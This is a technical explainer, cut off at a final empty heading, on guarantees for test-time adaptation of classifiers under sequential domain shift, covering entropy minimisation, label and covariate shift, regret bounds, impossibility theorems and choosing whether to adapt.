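# Guarantees for test-time adaptation under sequential domain shift

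## What test-time adaptation does and what a guarantee would say

Test-time adaptation (TTA) updates a trained machine-learning model while it is in use, using only the unlabelled inputs it receives. A classifier trained on labelled examples from one set of conditions makes more errors under others, such as with another hospital's scanner, on another city's roads, or with rain on the camera lens. Labelling new data and retraining takes time and money, whereas the unlabelled inputs are free and contain some information about what has changed. The idea predates modern deep networks. *A Comprehensive Survey on Test-Time Adaptation under Distribution Shifts* (Liang, He and Tan, 2023) traces it to 1998, when Wegmann and colleagues adapted a speech model to a new speaker from unlabelled data.

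The same updates can also make a model worse, and this can go unnoticed because measuring error requires the missing labels. A guarantee would be a proof, under assumptions stated in advance, that the harm is limited or that the model improves.

### The deployment

A domain is a joint distribution over inputs $x$ and labels $y$. Supervised training on a source domain $P_0$ produces a source model with parameters $\theta_1$. If the operator deploys this model and never updates it, it is called a frozen model. Test-time adaptation instead updates the model on a stream of batches $D_1, D_2, \dots, D_T$, where the inputs in $D_t$ come from a domain $P_t$ that may differ from $P_0$ and from the domains of neighbouring batches. At step $t$, the current model $\theta_t$ predicts a label for each input in $D_t$. An update rule then turns $\theta_t$ into $\theta_{t+1}$, usually by lowering a proxy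 loss, which stands in for the true loss and can be computed without labels. The true labels exist, but the system never receives them.

Methods differ in whether they predict or update first. Corrales and Ríos Insua (2026), in *A probabilistic framework for online test-time adaptation*, observe that most methods implicitly let the current batch influence the model before it predicts on that batch. In supervised online learning, this would leak the batch's labels into the predictions, but test-time adaptation avoids the problem because its updates use no labels.

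### One step of entropy minimisation

The best-known proxy loss is the entropy of the model's predictions, which Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020), in *Tent*, introduced as a way to adapt an off-the-shelf network. For predicted class probabilities $p_c$ the entropy is

$$H = -\sum_c p_c \log p_c,$$

which is zero when the model puts all its probability on one class and largest when it spreads it evenly. The reasoning is that confident predictions tend to be correct, so pushing towards confidence should push towards correctness. Tent leaves almost all of the network alone. It works on the normalisation layers, which subtract a mean from each internal feature, divide by a standard deviation, and then apply a learned scale $\gamma$ and shift $\beta$. Tent recomputes the mean and standard deviation on each test batch and adjusts $\gamma$ and $\beta$ by gradient descent on the entropy. These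 parameters make up less than 1% of the model.

A network with one feature and two classes is enough to show the step. Suppose a batch contains two inputs, A and B, with feature values 3 and 7. Their mean is 5 and their standard deviation is 2, so their normalised values $\bar{x}$ are −1 and +1. The scale $\gamma$ starts at 1 and the shift $\beta$ at 0. The frozen final layer adds 0.5, so the logit is $z = \gamma \bar{x} + \beta + 0.5$ and the probability of class 1 is $p = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. For two classes, the derivative of the entropy with respect to the logit is $-z\,p(1-p)$, the form that Corrales and Ríos Insua use. Multiplying this by $\bar{x}$ for $\gamma$ and by 1 for $\beta$, then averaging over the batch, gives gradients of −0.171 and −0.053. Descent subtracts the gradient, although the diagram in the Tent paper prints a plus sign. With a step size of 1, far larger than anyone would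 use in practice, $\gamma$ becomes 1.171 and $\beta$ becomes 0.053.

| | Input A | Input B |
|---|---|---|
| Normalised feature | −1 | +1 |
| Logit before the update | −0.50 | 1.50 |
| Probability of class 1 before | 0.378 | 0.818 |
| Entropy derivative at the logit | +0.118 | −0.224 |
| Logit after the update | −0.62 | 1.72 |
| Probability of class 1 after | 0.350 | 0.849 |

Average entropy falls from 0.569 to 0.536 as both predictions become more confident. The decision threshold moves from −0.50 to −0.47 on the normalised feature, away from A, the input it was closer to. In Tent's default scheme, the new $\gamma$ and $\beta$ take effect only on the next batch, so the last two rows show what the model would output if it processed the same batch again.

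Whether this was an improvement depends on the labels, which the calculation does not use. If A belongs to class 0 and B to class 1, the average cross-entropy loss (minus the log of the probability given to the true class) falls from 0.338 to 0.298. If both belong to class 1, it rises from 0.588 to 0.606. The update and the drop in entropy are the same in both cases.

Wang and colleagues report both outcomes. On CIFAR-10-C, a benchmark of small photographs degraded by effects such as noise, blur and weather, the frozen model erred on 40.8% of images at the highest severity. Recomputing the normalisation statistics alone lowered this to 17.3%, and Tent's entropy minimisation lowered it to 14.3%. But when a model trained on handwritten digits was tested on photographs of house numbers, Tent raised the error from 71.3% to 79.8%. Lower entropy does not require better predictions, because the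 entropy for a single input reaches zero if the model gives all probability to whichever class already leads. Sharing $\gamma$ and $\beta$ across a batch makes this degenerate solution harder to reach, though a long run of updates can still end in collapse, in which the model stops predicting classes that still occur.

The other basic update is self-training. The current model labels the batch, and a new model fits those labels as if they were true:

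$$\hat{y}_i = \arg\max_k\, p(k \mid x_i; \theta_t), \qquad \theta_{t+1} = \arg\min_\theta \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \ell(\theta; x_i, \hat{y}_i).$$

The $\hat{y}_i$ are pseudo-labels, and $\ell$ is the ordinary supervised loss. Many versions give doubtful pseudo-labels less weight. On the batch above, A gets pseudo-label 0 and B gets 1, and the cross-entropy derivatives at the logits are +0.378 and −0.182. The derivative is therefore larger in magnitude for A, the doubtful input. Under entropy minimisation it was larger for B, the confident one, and would have been zero for an input exactly on the threshold.

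### What changes, and in what order

A domain has two parts that can move, the inputs and their relation to the labels, and the literature sorts shifts accordingly.

Under *covariate shift*, the distribution of inputs changes but the probability of each label given the input does not. For example, a road-sign classifier trained in clear weather may start receiving pictures taken in fog, but the correct label for a picture of a stop sign is still "stop sign".

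*Label shift* is a change in the class proportions while the distribution of inputs within each class stays the same. For example, a clinic's test might come back positive for 90% of ill patients and 10% of healthy ones all year. In summer, 10% of the patients are ill, and half of those who test positive have the disease. In winter, half the patients are ill, and 90% of those who test positive have the disease. The probability of illness given a positive test changes only because the class proportions do, so anyone who learns the new proportions can compute the correction.

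In *conditional shift* proper, the same input can get a different label. Suppose a health authority lowers the blood-pressure reading that counts as hypertension from 140 to 130. The patients and their readings are the same, but those with readings between 130 and 140 now have a different label. *Certifying Whether to Adapt* (Ariq, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) gives an extreme example in which two domains have identical inputs, but every label is 0 in one and 1 in the other. No amount of unlabelled data can tell these domains apart, so some assumption about the labels is unavoidable.

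Real shifts often mix these. In *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence*, Niu, Chen and colleagues (2026) classify image corruptions and sensor changes under covariate shift, as most authors do, but note that covariate shift and label shift commonly occur together in deployment.

Domain shifts also differ in their timing. The shift is *abrupt* when a car enters a tunnel and *gradual* when it drives through dusk. A car that makes the same commute every day sees a *recurring* stream, in which old domains come back. Many experiments avoid the issue by resetting the model to its source weights before each new domain, which Niu and colleagues call unrealistic for long deployments. The order of arrival within one domain matters too. Jhawar and Wang (2026), in *When is Test-Time Adaptation Identifiable From Unlabeled Evidence?*, rearranged the same images into a different sequence and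 found that the best choice among four adaptation methods and the frozen model could change.

To put a size on a shift, much of the theory uses the Wasserstein distance. Picture each distribution as a heap of probability mass. The distance is the least total work, mass times distance moved, that reshapes one heap into the other:

$$W_1(P,Q) = \inf_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}_{(u,v)\sim\pi}\,[\,d(u,v)\,],$$

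where $\pi$ ranges over all ways of pairing mass in $P$ with mass in $Q$, and $d$ is the distance between two points. Sliding every input up by 1 gives a distance of 1. Moving a fifth of the mass by 3 and leaving the rest alone gives 0.6.

Adding up the distances between successive domains measures how much a stream moves in total. Ten steps of 0.1 in the same direction and one jump of 1 have the same total, so a bound that depends only on the total cannot distinguish a gradual shift, such as dusk, from a sudden one, such as entering a tunnel. A stream that moves by 1 and then returns has a total of 2, even though it ends where it began. *On the Learnability of Test-Time Adaptation* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measures distance over inputs and labels jointly, so that changes in labelling count too. An operator who sees only inputs can estimate only part of this distance.

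### Risk, excess risk and regret

A model's risk on a domain is its expected loss there, $R_t(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_t}[\ell(\theta;x,y)]$. With 0-1 loss, which is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise, risk is the error rate, so a model that is wrong on 8% of inputs has risk 0.08.

Excess risk is the difference between a model's risk and that of a comparison model on the same domain. It can be computed in a toy example from Jhawar and Wang. Inputs are single numbers that cluster around −2 for class −1 and +2 for class +1, both with standard deviation 1. The frozen model's threshold is 0. The adaptation, called recentring, moves the threshold to the mean of the unlabelled inputs. We assume the batch is large enough to estimate that mean accurately.

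If every input shifts up by 1, the frozen model errs 8.0% of the time and the recentred one 2.3%, so the excess risk of recentring relative to the frozen model is −5.7 percentage points. If instead both clusters stay where they were but class +1 makes up three quarters of the inputs, the mean is again 1 and recentring makes the same adjustment. In this case it raises the error from 2.3% to 11.9%, an excess risk of almost 10 percentage points.

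What an excess-risk guarantee means depends on the comparison model, and papers choose different ones. Ariq and colleagues use a baseline fixed in advance, which can be the frozen model. Others use the lowest-risk model in some class. Zhou and colleagues use the model near the source model that minimises the *proxy* loss, because an algorithm without labels can hardly aim at anything else. That is fair to the algorithm, but an adapted model can have a small excess risk by this measure and still be much worse than the frozen model. If the frozen model errs 20% of the time, the proxy-minimising model 30% and the adapted model 31%, the excess risk is one point, although adaptation has raised the error rate by eleven points.

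Dynamic regret adds excess risk up along the stream, against a comparison model $\theta_t^\star$ that may change at every step:

$$\mathrm{Reg}(T) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \big[ R_t(\theta_t) - R_t(\theta_t^\star) \big].$$

Suppose an adapting model has error rates of 0.30, 0.20 and 0.12 on three successive batches, and the best model for each batch would have had 0.10, 0.15 and 0.12. The dynamic regret is 0.20 + 0.05 + 0 = 0.25. Against a single model with an error rate of 0.18 on every batch, the regret would be only 0.08. The usual aim is for total regret to grow more slowly than $T$, so that the average regret per batch shrinks to zero.

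### Five statements that go by the name of guarantee

Niu and colleagues conclude that existing theoretical guarantees hold only for particular objectives, update rules and streams. These guarantees are hard to compare, partly because they bound different quantities.

The simplest guarantee is a bound on absolute error, for example that with probability at least 95%, the adapted model errs on at most 20% of inputs from this domain. A hospital would want this guarantee. But it can hold even when adaptation increased the error, since a frozen model with 5% error and an adapted one with 18% both satisfy it. Ariq and colleagues likewise note that their own absolute bounds do not compare two predictors. A bound can also be vacuous, such as an upper limit of 1.3 on the error rate, which can never exceed 1.

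Work descended from online learning usually bounds error relative to the best available model, either at each step or as dynamic regret. *Online Label Shift* (Baby, Garg and colleagues, 2023) and *Adapting to Online Label Shift with Provable Guarantees* (2022) prove regret bounds for label shift on unlabelled streams. Such a bound doesn't limit absolute error, since the best available model may itself be wrong 40% of the time. It also doesn't rule out harm. If the frozen model is one of the candidates for "best", staying within two points of the best model's error means that adapting adds at most two points of error, and a regret bound limits only the average loss. If the comparison model is the one that minimises a proxy instead of the error itself, the bound doesn't limit the harm from adapting at all.

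A guarantee that the adapted model never does worse than the frozen model, $R_t(\theta_t) \le R_t(\theta_1)$, needs a different mechanism. Ariq and colleagues compute an upper bound on the excess risk of a candidate update. They deploy the candidate only if the bound is below zero by a chosen margin, and otherwise keep the old model. Never updating the model also satisfies this guarantee, even when the frozen model is bad and a much better one is available.

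Zhou and colleagues argue that averages don't show how long performance stays poor after conditions change, which is what users of an adapting system care about. They define recovery time as the first step after a shift from which, at every later step, the excess risk exceeds a target $\epsilon$ with probability at most $\delta$, provided the new domain doesn't change. A small regret does not guarantee a short recovery. Over 1,000 batches, an excess of 0.05 on every batch and an excess of 0.5 on only one unbroken run of 100 batches both give a regret of 50. A recovery time of 200 batches also places no limit on the error during those 200, when the adapting model may do much worse than the frozen one would have. If the domain changes again after 150 batches, the bound never applies.

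The last kind of guarantee covers an alarm rather than the model. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) presented a method meant to flag shifts that materially raise the risk and ignore harmless ones. In *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation*, Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2025) extended the approach to models that keep adapting without labels. Their monitor tracks the running risk, which is the average of the model's risk over all steps so far. If the running risk never exceeds the source risk plus a tolerance, the probability that the monitor ever raises an alarm is guaranteed to be at most a chosen level. They want to limit false alarms because one can lead to expensive, unnecessary retraining of a large model.

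A monitor that never raises an alarm has no false alarms, so the bound on false alarms doesn't guarantee that the monitor will catch a failure, and it doesn't limit the model's error while the monitor is silent. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) therefore treats the speed of correct detection as a separate goal. The running average adds further delay. Suppose the source risk is 5%, the tolerance is five percentage points, and the model has run at 5% error for 900 batches when its error jumps to 50%. The average takes 113 more batches to pass 10%, and an alarm before then would count as false.

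## What unlabelled inputs cannot reveal

Two domains with identical inputs and opposite labels, as in the example from Ariq and colleagues, set a limit on every adaptation method. Call the domains $P$ and $P'$. A method starts from a source model, reads a stream of unlabelled inputs and outputs a classifier $h$. The inputs follow the same distribution in both domains, so the method is exactly as likely to output a given $h$ in one as in the other. Every input that $h$ gets right under $P$ it gets wrong under $P'$, so

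$$R_P(h) + R_{P'}(h) = 1.$$

The method's expected error is therefore at least 50% in one of the two domains, no better than tossing a coin. This holds for any model size or stream length, but a single labelled example would be enough to tell the two domains apart.

The minimum error is lower when the domains disagree on fewer inputs. If they label only a fifth of the inputs differently, a method's errors on that fifth sum to 20 percentage points across the two domains, so its expected error must be at least 10% in one of them. A hospital therefore can't get a guarantee of 5% error from unlabelled scans unless other information rules out one of the two labellings.

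A system can return a set of possible labels instead of a single one. A set containing every label always includes the true one, but larger sets are less informative. Han, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift*, construct two domains that have the same input distribution but place one class in different regions. They prove that any label-free rule that includes the true label often enough, for every class and in both domains, must return unnecessarily large sets in one of them. More unlabelled inputs don't help, because they only improve the estimate of the input distribution that the two domains share. Han and colleagues point out that assuming covariate shift or label shift can remove the ambiguity, because it rules out some of the domains that would otherwise fit the observations.

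### Assumptions that fall short

In *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010) asked which assumptions about the source and target domains are enough for adaptation to succeed. Their learner has labelled source examples and unlabelled target inputs, all available at once. A test-time method never has more information than this, and usually has less because it keeps only the source model, so their impossibility results also apply to test-time methods.

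They looked at covariate shift and at two numerical conditions. The HΔH-distance measures how different the two sets of inputs look to a class $\mathcal H$ of classifiers. It is twice the largest difference in the probability that any two classifiers in $\mathcal H$ disagree:

$$d_{\mathcal H\Delta\mathcal H}(P,Q) = 2\sup_{h,h'\in\mathcal H}\big|\Pr_P[h(x)\neq h'(x)] - \Pr_Q[h(x)\neq h'(x)]\big|.$$

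The joint error is the lowest sum of errors on the two domains that a single classifier in $\mathcal H$ can reach:

$$\lambda = \inf_{h\in\mathcal H}\big[R_P(h)+R_Q(h)\big].$$

Earlier work had proved that a small distance and a small joint error together suffice, because a classifier's error rates on the two domains can differ by at most the sum of these two quantities. Ben-David and colleagues proved that covariate shift, the more familiar assumption, cannot replace either condition.

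An example with 100 points on a line, numbered 0 to 99, shows why a small distance and covariate shift are not enough. Source inputs are uniformly distributed over the odd points and target inputs over the even ones. The class $\mathcal H$ contains threshold classifiers, which output 1 below some threshold and 0 at or above it. Any two of these classifiers differ on an interval, and the numbers of odd and even points in an interval differ by at most one. Each point has probability 0.02 in its own domain, so the distance is 0.04.

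All source labels are 0, and the target labels are either all 0 or all 1. Covariate shift holds in both cases because the domains share no points, so no point changes its label. The learner receives the same data in both cases, so its target error rates in the two cases sum to 1. If the target labels are all 1, the joint error is 0.98. For a classifier that is perfect on the source, adding the distance gives an upper bound of 1.02 on the target error, which is true but vacuous because an error rate can't exceed 1.

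Assuming both a small joint error and covariate shift is insufficient for a related reason. Suppose source inputs are spread evenly over the interval from 0 to 1, with label 0 between 0.85 and 0.95 and label 1 everywhere else. All target inputs lie above 0.95, where they again alternate with source points. Their labels are either all 1 or all 0. If they are all 1, a classifier that always answers 1 is wrong on 10% of source inputs and no target inputs. If they are all 0, a threshold at 0.85 is wrong on 5% of source inputs and no target inputs. The joint error is small in both cases, but the good classifiers differ, and the learner cannot tell which one to use. The HΔH-distance is 1.9 out of a possible 2, because the region above 0.95 contains all of the target inputs but only 5% of the source inputs.

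In each construction, for every learner and every sample size, there is a target labelling on which the learner errs on at least half of the target inputs with probability at least one half.

Real domains often overlap, unlike the alternating points, but Ben-David and colleagues note that every point could have a tiny probability in both domains without changing the outcome. Covariate shift constrains only the labels of identical inputs, and when possible inputs far outnumber the sample, as with photographs, the learner almost never sees the same input twice. In the second construction, all the source points next to the target points have label 1. Guessing that the target labels are also 1, as most people would, requires a further smoothness assumption that nearby inputs share labels. This assumption is often reasonable for images, and the theorems don't rule out guarantees that use it.

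An operator can use unlabelled inputs to estimate the distance, but not the joint error, which depends on the target labels. *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Stavropoulos, 2026) sharpens the classical bound by training for a different objective, which removes a term for the best achievable source error. The joint error remains, because it is unavoidable in the worst case and the learner generally cannot estimate it without test labels. Even if learners may refuse to answer when the target inputs look too different, their guarantees for the cases they accept include the joint error.

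All of these results concern the worst case, and a deployment may be much easier. Dong, Liu and Mao (2025), in *On the Hardness of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, study the average case under covariate shift, using a probability distribution over source inputs, target inputs and labelling rules. The best learner then gives each target input its most probable label, given everything observed. Suppose the observations leave an 80% chance that a group of inputs has label 1 and a 20% chance that it has label 0. The best learner predicts 1 and has an expected error of 20% on the group, however many more unlabelled inputs arrive. Dong and colleagues use this remaining uncertainty to derive a lower bound on the risk of any learner. They assume that the learner knows the distribution over labelling rules in advance. An operator would have to estimate it from earlier, labelled deployments.

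### Estimating accuracy without labels

*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) shows that even estimating only the current model's accuracy is no easier in general. Suppose we know the source domain completely and the distribution of target inputs exactly, and perhaps make some assumptions about the shift. Together, these determine the accuracy of an arbitrary classifier on the target domain if and only if they determine the probability of each label given each target input.

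If the label probabilities are known, so is every classifier's error rate, because the input distribution and the label probabilities together determine it. To see why the label probabilities must be known, suppose there are two classes and two sets of label probabilities, $p$ and $p'$, that both fit what we know but differ on some inputs. A classifier could answer 0 wherever $p$ gives label 1 a higher probability than $p'$ does, and 1 wherever $p$ gives it a lower one. On each of those inputs, it is more likely to be wrong under $p$ than under $p'$. It therefore has two possible error rates, and the data cannot show which is correct. For a particular deployed model, the differences between $p$ and $p'$ might cancel across inputs and leave a single error rate, but an estimator that works for every model cannot rely on this.

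The clinic from the previous section cannot tell from its test results alone whether it faces label shift or covariate shift, but the test's error rate depends on which it is. In summer 18% of its tests are positive, and in winter half are. If this is label shift, half the patients are now ill and the test is still wrong for 10% of patients. If it is covariate shift, half of those who test positive are healthy, as in summer, so the test is wrong for about 26% of patients.

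Garg and colleagues give an example with two bell-shaped clusters and state that the two error rates differ for every classifier. However, the rates are equal when the source classes are balanced and the threshold lies midway between the clusters. They miss this exception because of a sign error in their last step. Their general result doesn't depend on this example.

"Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance" also proposes a practical estimator, average thresholded confidence (ATC). ATC sets a confidence threshold so that the share of held-out source examples below it equals the source error. The share of target inputs below the same threshold is then the estimated target error. For example, if the source error is 8% and 21% of target inputs fall below the threshold, the estimated target error is 21%. On most of the paper's datasets, the estimate was off by less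 than 6 percentage points on average. When the target contained subpopulations that were absent from training, such as new kinds of animal within a known class, the better variant of ATC was off by an average of between 7 and 18 points.

Later methods have improved on this only moderately. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compares a model's predictions with those of a large image-and-text model trained on much broader data. Across 18 combinations of dataset and shift, its estimates missed the true error rate by 6.5 points on average, against about 8.5 for ATC. The averages for single combinations ranged from 2 to 12 points. None of these figures is a bound, and a miss of 6.5 points can easily exceed the gain or loss from adapting. Comparing two models on the same inputs may be easier, since some of the estimation error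 could cancel.

The proxy loss also predicts accuracy poorly. Shamsi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification*, ran an entropy-based method called DeYO five times on the same blurred photographs, changing only the random seed. The final entropies were between 0.241 and 0.249, but the accuracies ranged from 32.9% to 45.1%. The run with the lowest entropy had an accuracy of 34.6%. The labels were the same in every run, so these results show a weakness of entropy as a signal, but they don't show that every label-free signal would fail.

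### Whether to adapt at all

To choose between the models, an operator only needs to know which has the lower error rate, but the threshold example above shows that unlabelled inputs may not reveal even that. The best source classifier has its threshold at 0.85, so it predicts 0 on every target input. One common form of adaptation gives more weight to source examples that resemble the target inputs. Here those are the examples above 0.95, which all have label 1, so the reweighted classifier predicts 1 on the target. Reweighting therefore cuts the error from 100% to zero if the target labels are 1, but raises it from zero to 100% if they are 0.

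Jhawar and Wang state this more generally. An operator chooses from a fixed set of actions, either keeping the frozen model or running one of several adaptation methods. A "world" is a domain together with the way its inputs arrive, including batch size and order. Before choosing, the operator computes some evidence from the unlabelled inputs, such as average entropy or the full list of the model's outputs. Regret is the chosen action's excess risk relative to the best available action in that world.

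Their two-world theorem concerns worlds 0 and 1, which produce evidence with the same distribution $Q$ but have different best actions $a_0$ and $a_1$. After seeing evidence $z$, a selector chooses $a_0$ with probability $p_0(z)$ and $a_1$ with probability $p_1(z)$. These sum to at most 1, so

$$\Pr_0(\text{correct}) + \Pr_1(\text{correct}) = \int \big[p_0(z)+p_1(z)\big]\,dQ(z) \le 1.$$

If both worlds are equally likely, every selector is wrong at least half the time. If every wrong action raises the risk by at least $\Delta$, the average regret is at least $\Delta/2$.

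Their numerical example has only three possible inputs.

| | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 | Frozen error | Adapted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of inputs | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.30 | | |
| Frozen model's answer | 1 | 0 | 0 | | |
| Adapted model's answer | 0 | 1 | 0 | | |
| Probability of label 1, world A | 0.250 | 0.675 | 0.1875 | 0.5625 | 0.2500 |
| Probability of label 1, world B | 0.750 | 0.315 | 0.0625 | 0.2100 | 0.5275 |

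In world A, for instance, the frozen model's error is 0.45 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.675 + 0.30 × 0.1875 = 0.5625. Adapting more than halves the error in world A and more than doubles it in world B, but the inputs are the same in both. The wrong choice adds 0.3125 to the error in world A and 0.3175 in world B, so any selector that uses only the inputs has an average regret of at least 0.156, which never adapting achieves.

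Evidence is rarely identical in two real worlds, and the theorem has a version for evidence that is merely similar. The total variation distance $\mathrm{TV}(Q_0,Q_1)$ is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any one event. Let $A$ be the event that the selector chooses $a_0$. The selector can be right in world 1 only when $A$ does not happen, so

$$\Pr_0(\text{correct}) + \Pr_1(\text{correct}) \le Q_0(A) + 1 - Q_1(A) \le 1 + \mathrm{TV}(Q_0,Q_1).$$

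Halving this and subtracting from 1 gives an average probability of error of at least $(1-\mathrm{TV})/2$, and an average regret of at least $\Delta(1-\mathrm{TV})/2$. With a total variation of 0.2, a selector chooses wrongly at least 40% of the time on average. If the input distributions differ at all and the evidence keeps the raw inputs, collecting more independent inputs moves the total variation towards 1 and both bounds towards zero. The error bound stays at one half only when the evidence is identically distributed in both cases.

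The evidence does determine a best action when one action is best, or tied for best, in every world that could have produced it. If $\Theta(Q)$ is the set of worlds with evidence distribution $Q$, and $\mathcal A^*(\theta)$ the set of best actions in world $\theta$, the condition is

$$\bigcap_{\theta\in\Theta(Q)}\mathcal A^*(\theta) \neq \varnothing.$$

If one action is optimal in every compatible world, choosing it guarantees zero regret. Otherwise, every action has positive regret in at least one of those worlds.

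This condition is weaker than knowing the error rates. In the three-input example, both models answer 0 on input 3, so its label probability changes both error rates equally and cannot affect which is lower. Only the inputs on which the models disagree affect the comparison, and an operator can count those without labels. Their share also limits how much adaptation can raise the error rate. If the adapted model disagrees with the frozen one on 3% of inputs, its error rate can be at most three percentage points higher.

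### Shifts too small to correct

Adaptation has a cost even when its assumptions hold, because it estimates the shift from a finite batch. Jhawar and Wang calculate this cost for recentring, the adaptation from the previous section that moves a threshold to the mean of the unlabelled inputs. The inputs are

$$x = \delta + \mu y + \varepsilon,$$

where $y$ is −1 or +1 with equal probability, $\varepsilon$ is normal noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, and $\delta$ is the shift. The frozen model keeps its threshold at 0 and has error rate

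$$g(\delta) = \tfrac12\left[\Phi\!\left(\frac{\delta-\mu}{\sigma}\right) + \Phi\!\left(\frac{-\delta-\mu}{\sigma}\right)\right],$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. This rate is lowest at zero shift and rises steadily as the shift grows in either direction.

The mean of $n$ inputs is $\delta + E_n$, where $E_n$ is the average of $n$ independent values of $\mu y + \varepsilon$. Recentring therefore cancels the shift but leaves the threshold off by $E_n$. The recentred model's error rate on new inputs is $\mathbb E[g(E_n)]$, which does not depend on $\delta$. This rate is above $g(0)$, because $E_n$ is almost never exactly zero, and below one half, which $g$ approaches for very large shifts. The frozen model's error rate rises from $g(0)$ towards one half as $\delta$ increases from zero, so the two rates are equal at exactly one positive shift $\delta_c(n)$,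 above which recentring becomes more accurate than the frozen model.

To locate the crossing for large $n$, approximate $g$ near zero by $g(t) \approx g(0) + ct^2$ with $c > 0$. Each value of $\mu y+\varepsilon$ has mean zero and variance $\mu^2+\sigma^2$, so $E_n$ has variance $(\mu^2+\sigma^2)/n$. The two error rates are then approximately

$$\text{frozen: } g(0) + c\,\delta^2, \qquad \text{recentred: } g(0) + c\,\frac{\mu^2+\sigma^2}{n},$$

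and they are equal when

$$\delta_c(n) \approx \frac{\sqrt{\mu^2+\sigma^2}}{\sqrt n}.$$

For $\mu=2$ and $\sigma=1$, the critical shift is about $2.236/5 = 0.447$ with 25 inputs and $2.236/10 = 0.224$ with 100. Solving the exact equation gives 0.452 and 0.224. With no shift, recentring on 25 inputs raises the error from 2.3% to 3.4%. At a shift of 1, the frozen model's error is 8.0%, while recentring on 25 inputs still gives 3.4%.

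The distance between the classes counts as noise in this formula. If a batch of 25 happens to contain 15 inputs from class +1, its mean rises by 0.4 even though no shift has occurred. Under this approximation, the critical shift equals one standard error of the batch mean, so an operator who sees only the batch cannot reliably tell whether the true shift is above or below it. Mistakes near the critical shift do little harm, because the two error rates are nearly equal there.

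### When recentring moves the wrong way

A larger batch removes the estimation noise, but recentring still depends on the kind of shift. Suppose the clusters stay at −2 and +2 and class +1 grows to a share $\pi$ of the inputs. The mean moves to $\mu(2\pi-1)$, which is 1 when $\pi = 0.75$, and recentring moves the threshold there. The best threshold is where the two classes are equally likely given the input, which gives

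$$t^* = \frac{\sigma^2}{2\mu}\log\frac{1-\pi}{\pi}.$$

For $\pi = 0.75$, the best threshold $t^*$ is −0.27. As class +1 becomes more common, a doubtful input is more likely to belong to it, so the threshold should move left to count more inputs as +1, but recentring moves it right. The best threshold would lower the error from 2.3% to 1.9%, while recentring raises it to 11.9%, as calculated earlier. The error keeps rising as the threshold moves right from $t^*$, so under pure label shift, recentring on the true mean is worse than doing nothing for every $\pi$ other than one half.

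An operator who looks only at the mean therefore cannot distinguish a real shift of 1 from a change in class proportions that produces the same mean. With a large batch, the operator could tell them apart by the variance of the inputs, which is 5 after the real shift and 4 after the change in proportions.

### The same images in a different order

Many summaries, such as average entropy over a stream, also discard the order of the inputs. But a method that updates after every batch may end up with a different model if the inputs are reordered. If two orderings have different best actions, the two-world theorem applies to any selector that ignores order.

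Jhawar and Wang tested this on CIFAR-100-C, a set of corrupted photographs in 100 classes, and on DomainNet-126, where a model moves between styles such as photographs, paintings and sketches. The possible actions were keeping the model frozen, applying Tent, DeYO or ROID, and recomputing the normalisation statistics alone. They compared matched pairs of streams containing the same images, one in random order and the other in a temporally correlated order. The best action differed between the two streams in 157 of 270 pairs on CIFAR-100-C and in 33 of 36 on DomainNet-126.

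The frozen model was the best choice in 339 of the 675 CIFAR-100-C worlds and 41 of the 90 DomainNet-126 worlds, including all 36 with correlated order. The label-shift calculation suggests one reason. If consecutive images tend to share a class, each batch has unusual class proportions, and a method that subtracts the batch mean removes this difference as if it were domain shift. In a subset of CIFAR-100-C worlds, reducing the batch size from 200 images to 20 also changed the best action half the time.

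They then trained selectors to predict the best action from unlabelled evidence. They trained the selectors on other worlds, where the labels were known, and tested them on worlds with a corruption or pair of domains absent from training. For comparison, they included MORPHEUS, an existing selector that uses either entropy or the geometry of the model's internal features. The table gives average regret in percentage points.

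| Basis for the choice | CIFAR-100-C | DomainNet-126 |
|---|---|---|
| Never adapt | 4.98 | 1.93 |
| MORPHEUS, entropy | 4.14 | 4.89 |
| MORPHEUS, feature geometry (better version) | 1.17 | not reported |
| Detailed summaries that ignore order | 1.25 | 1.93 |
| Summaries that keep order | 0.31 | 0.03 |

On DomainNet-126, the order-blind selector had the same regret as never adapting, and the entropy version of MORPHEUS did much worse. A selector using just eleven numbers that describe how the frozen model's outputs vary between successive windows of the stream had a regret of 0.03, and a simple linear model using the same numbers had a regret of 0.06. On the 82 CIFAR-100-C pairs with the strongest reversals, the order-aware selector changed its choice in 93% of cases. MORPHEUS never did, because its evidence was the same for both orders.

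These experiments were designed so that order matters. On DomainNet-126, recognising a correlated stream is nearly enough to choose the best method, because the frozen model always won on those streams and ROID won on most of the others. When Jhawar and Wang instead trained and tested the selectors on randomised CIFAR-100-C deployments, the order-aware selector lost its advantage. Its regret was 0.34 points, compared with 0.21 and 0.29 for the two geometry versions of MORPHEUS. A selector's low regret therefore holds for the family of deployments on which it was trained and tested, and unlabelled inputs alone may not show whether a new deployment belongs to that family.

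## Guarantees when only the class proportions or only the inputs change

The impossibility results depend on the target labels being able to change while the inputs stay the same. But Garg and colleagues note that under either label shift or covariate shift, the distribution of target inputs determines the probability of each label given each input, and therefore every classifier's error rate.

Each case needs one further condition. Under covariate shift, the source data must cover the target inputs. Under label shift, the classes must be linearly independent, meaning that no mixture of some classes can produce the same distribution of inputs as a mixture of the others. Lecestre (2025) explains in *Non-asymptotic analysis of label shift quantification* that without this condition, several sets of class proportions fit the same inputs.

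### Recovering the class proportions

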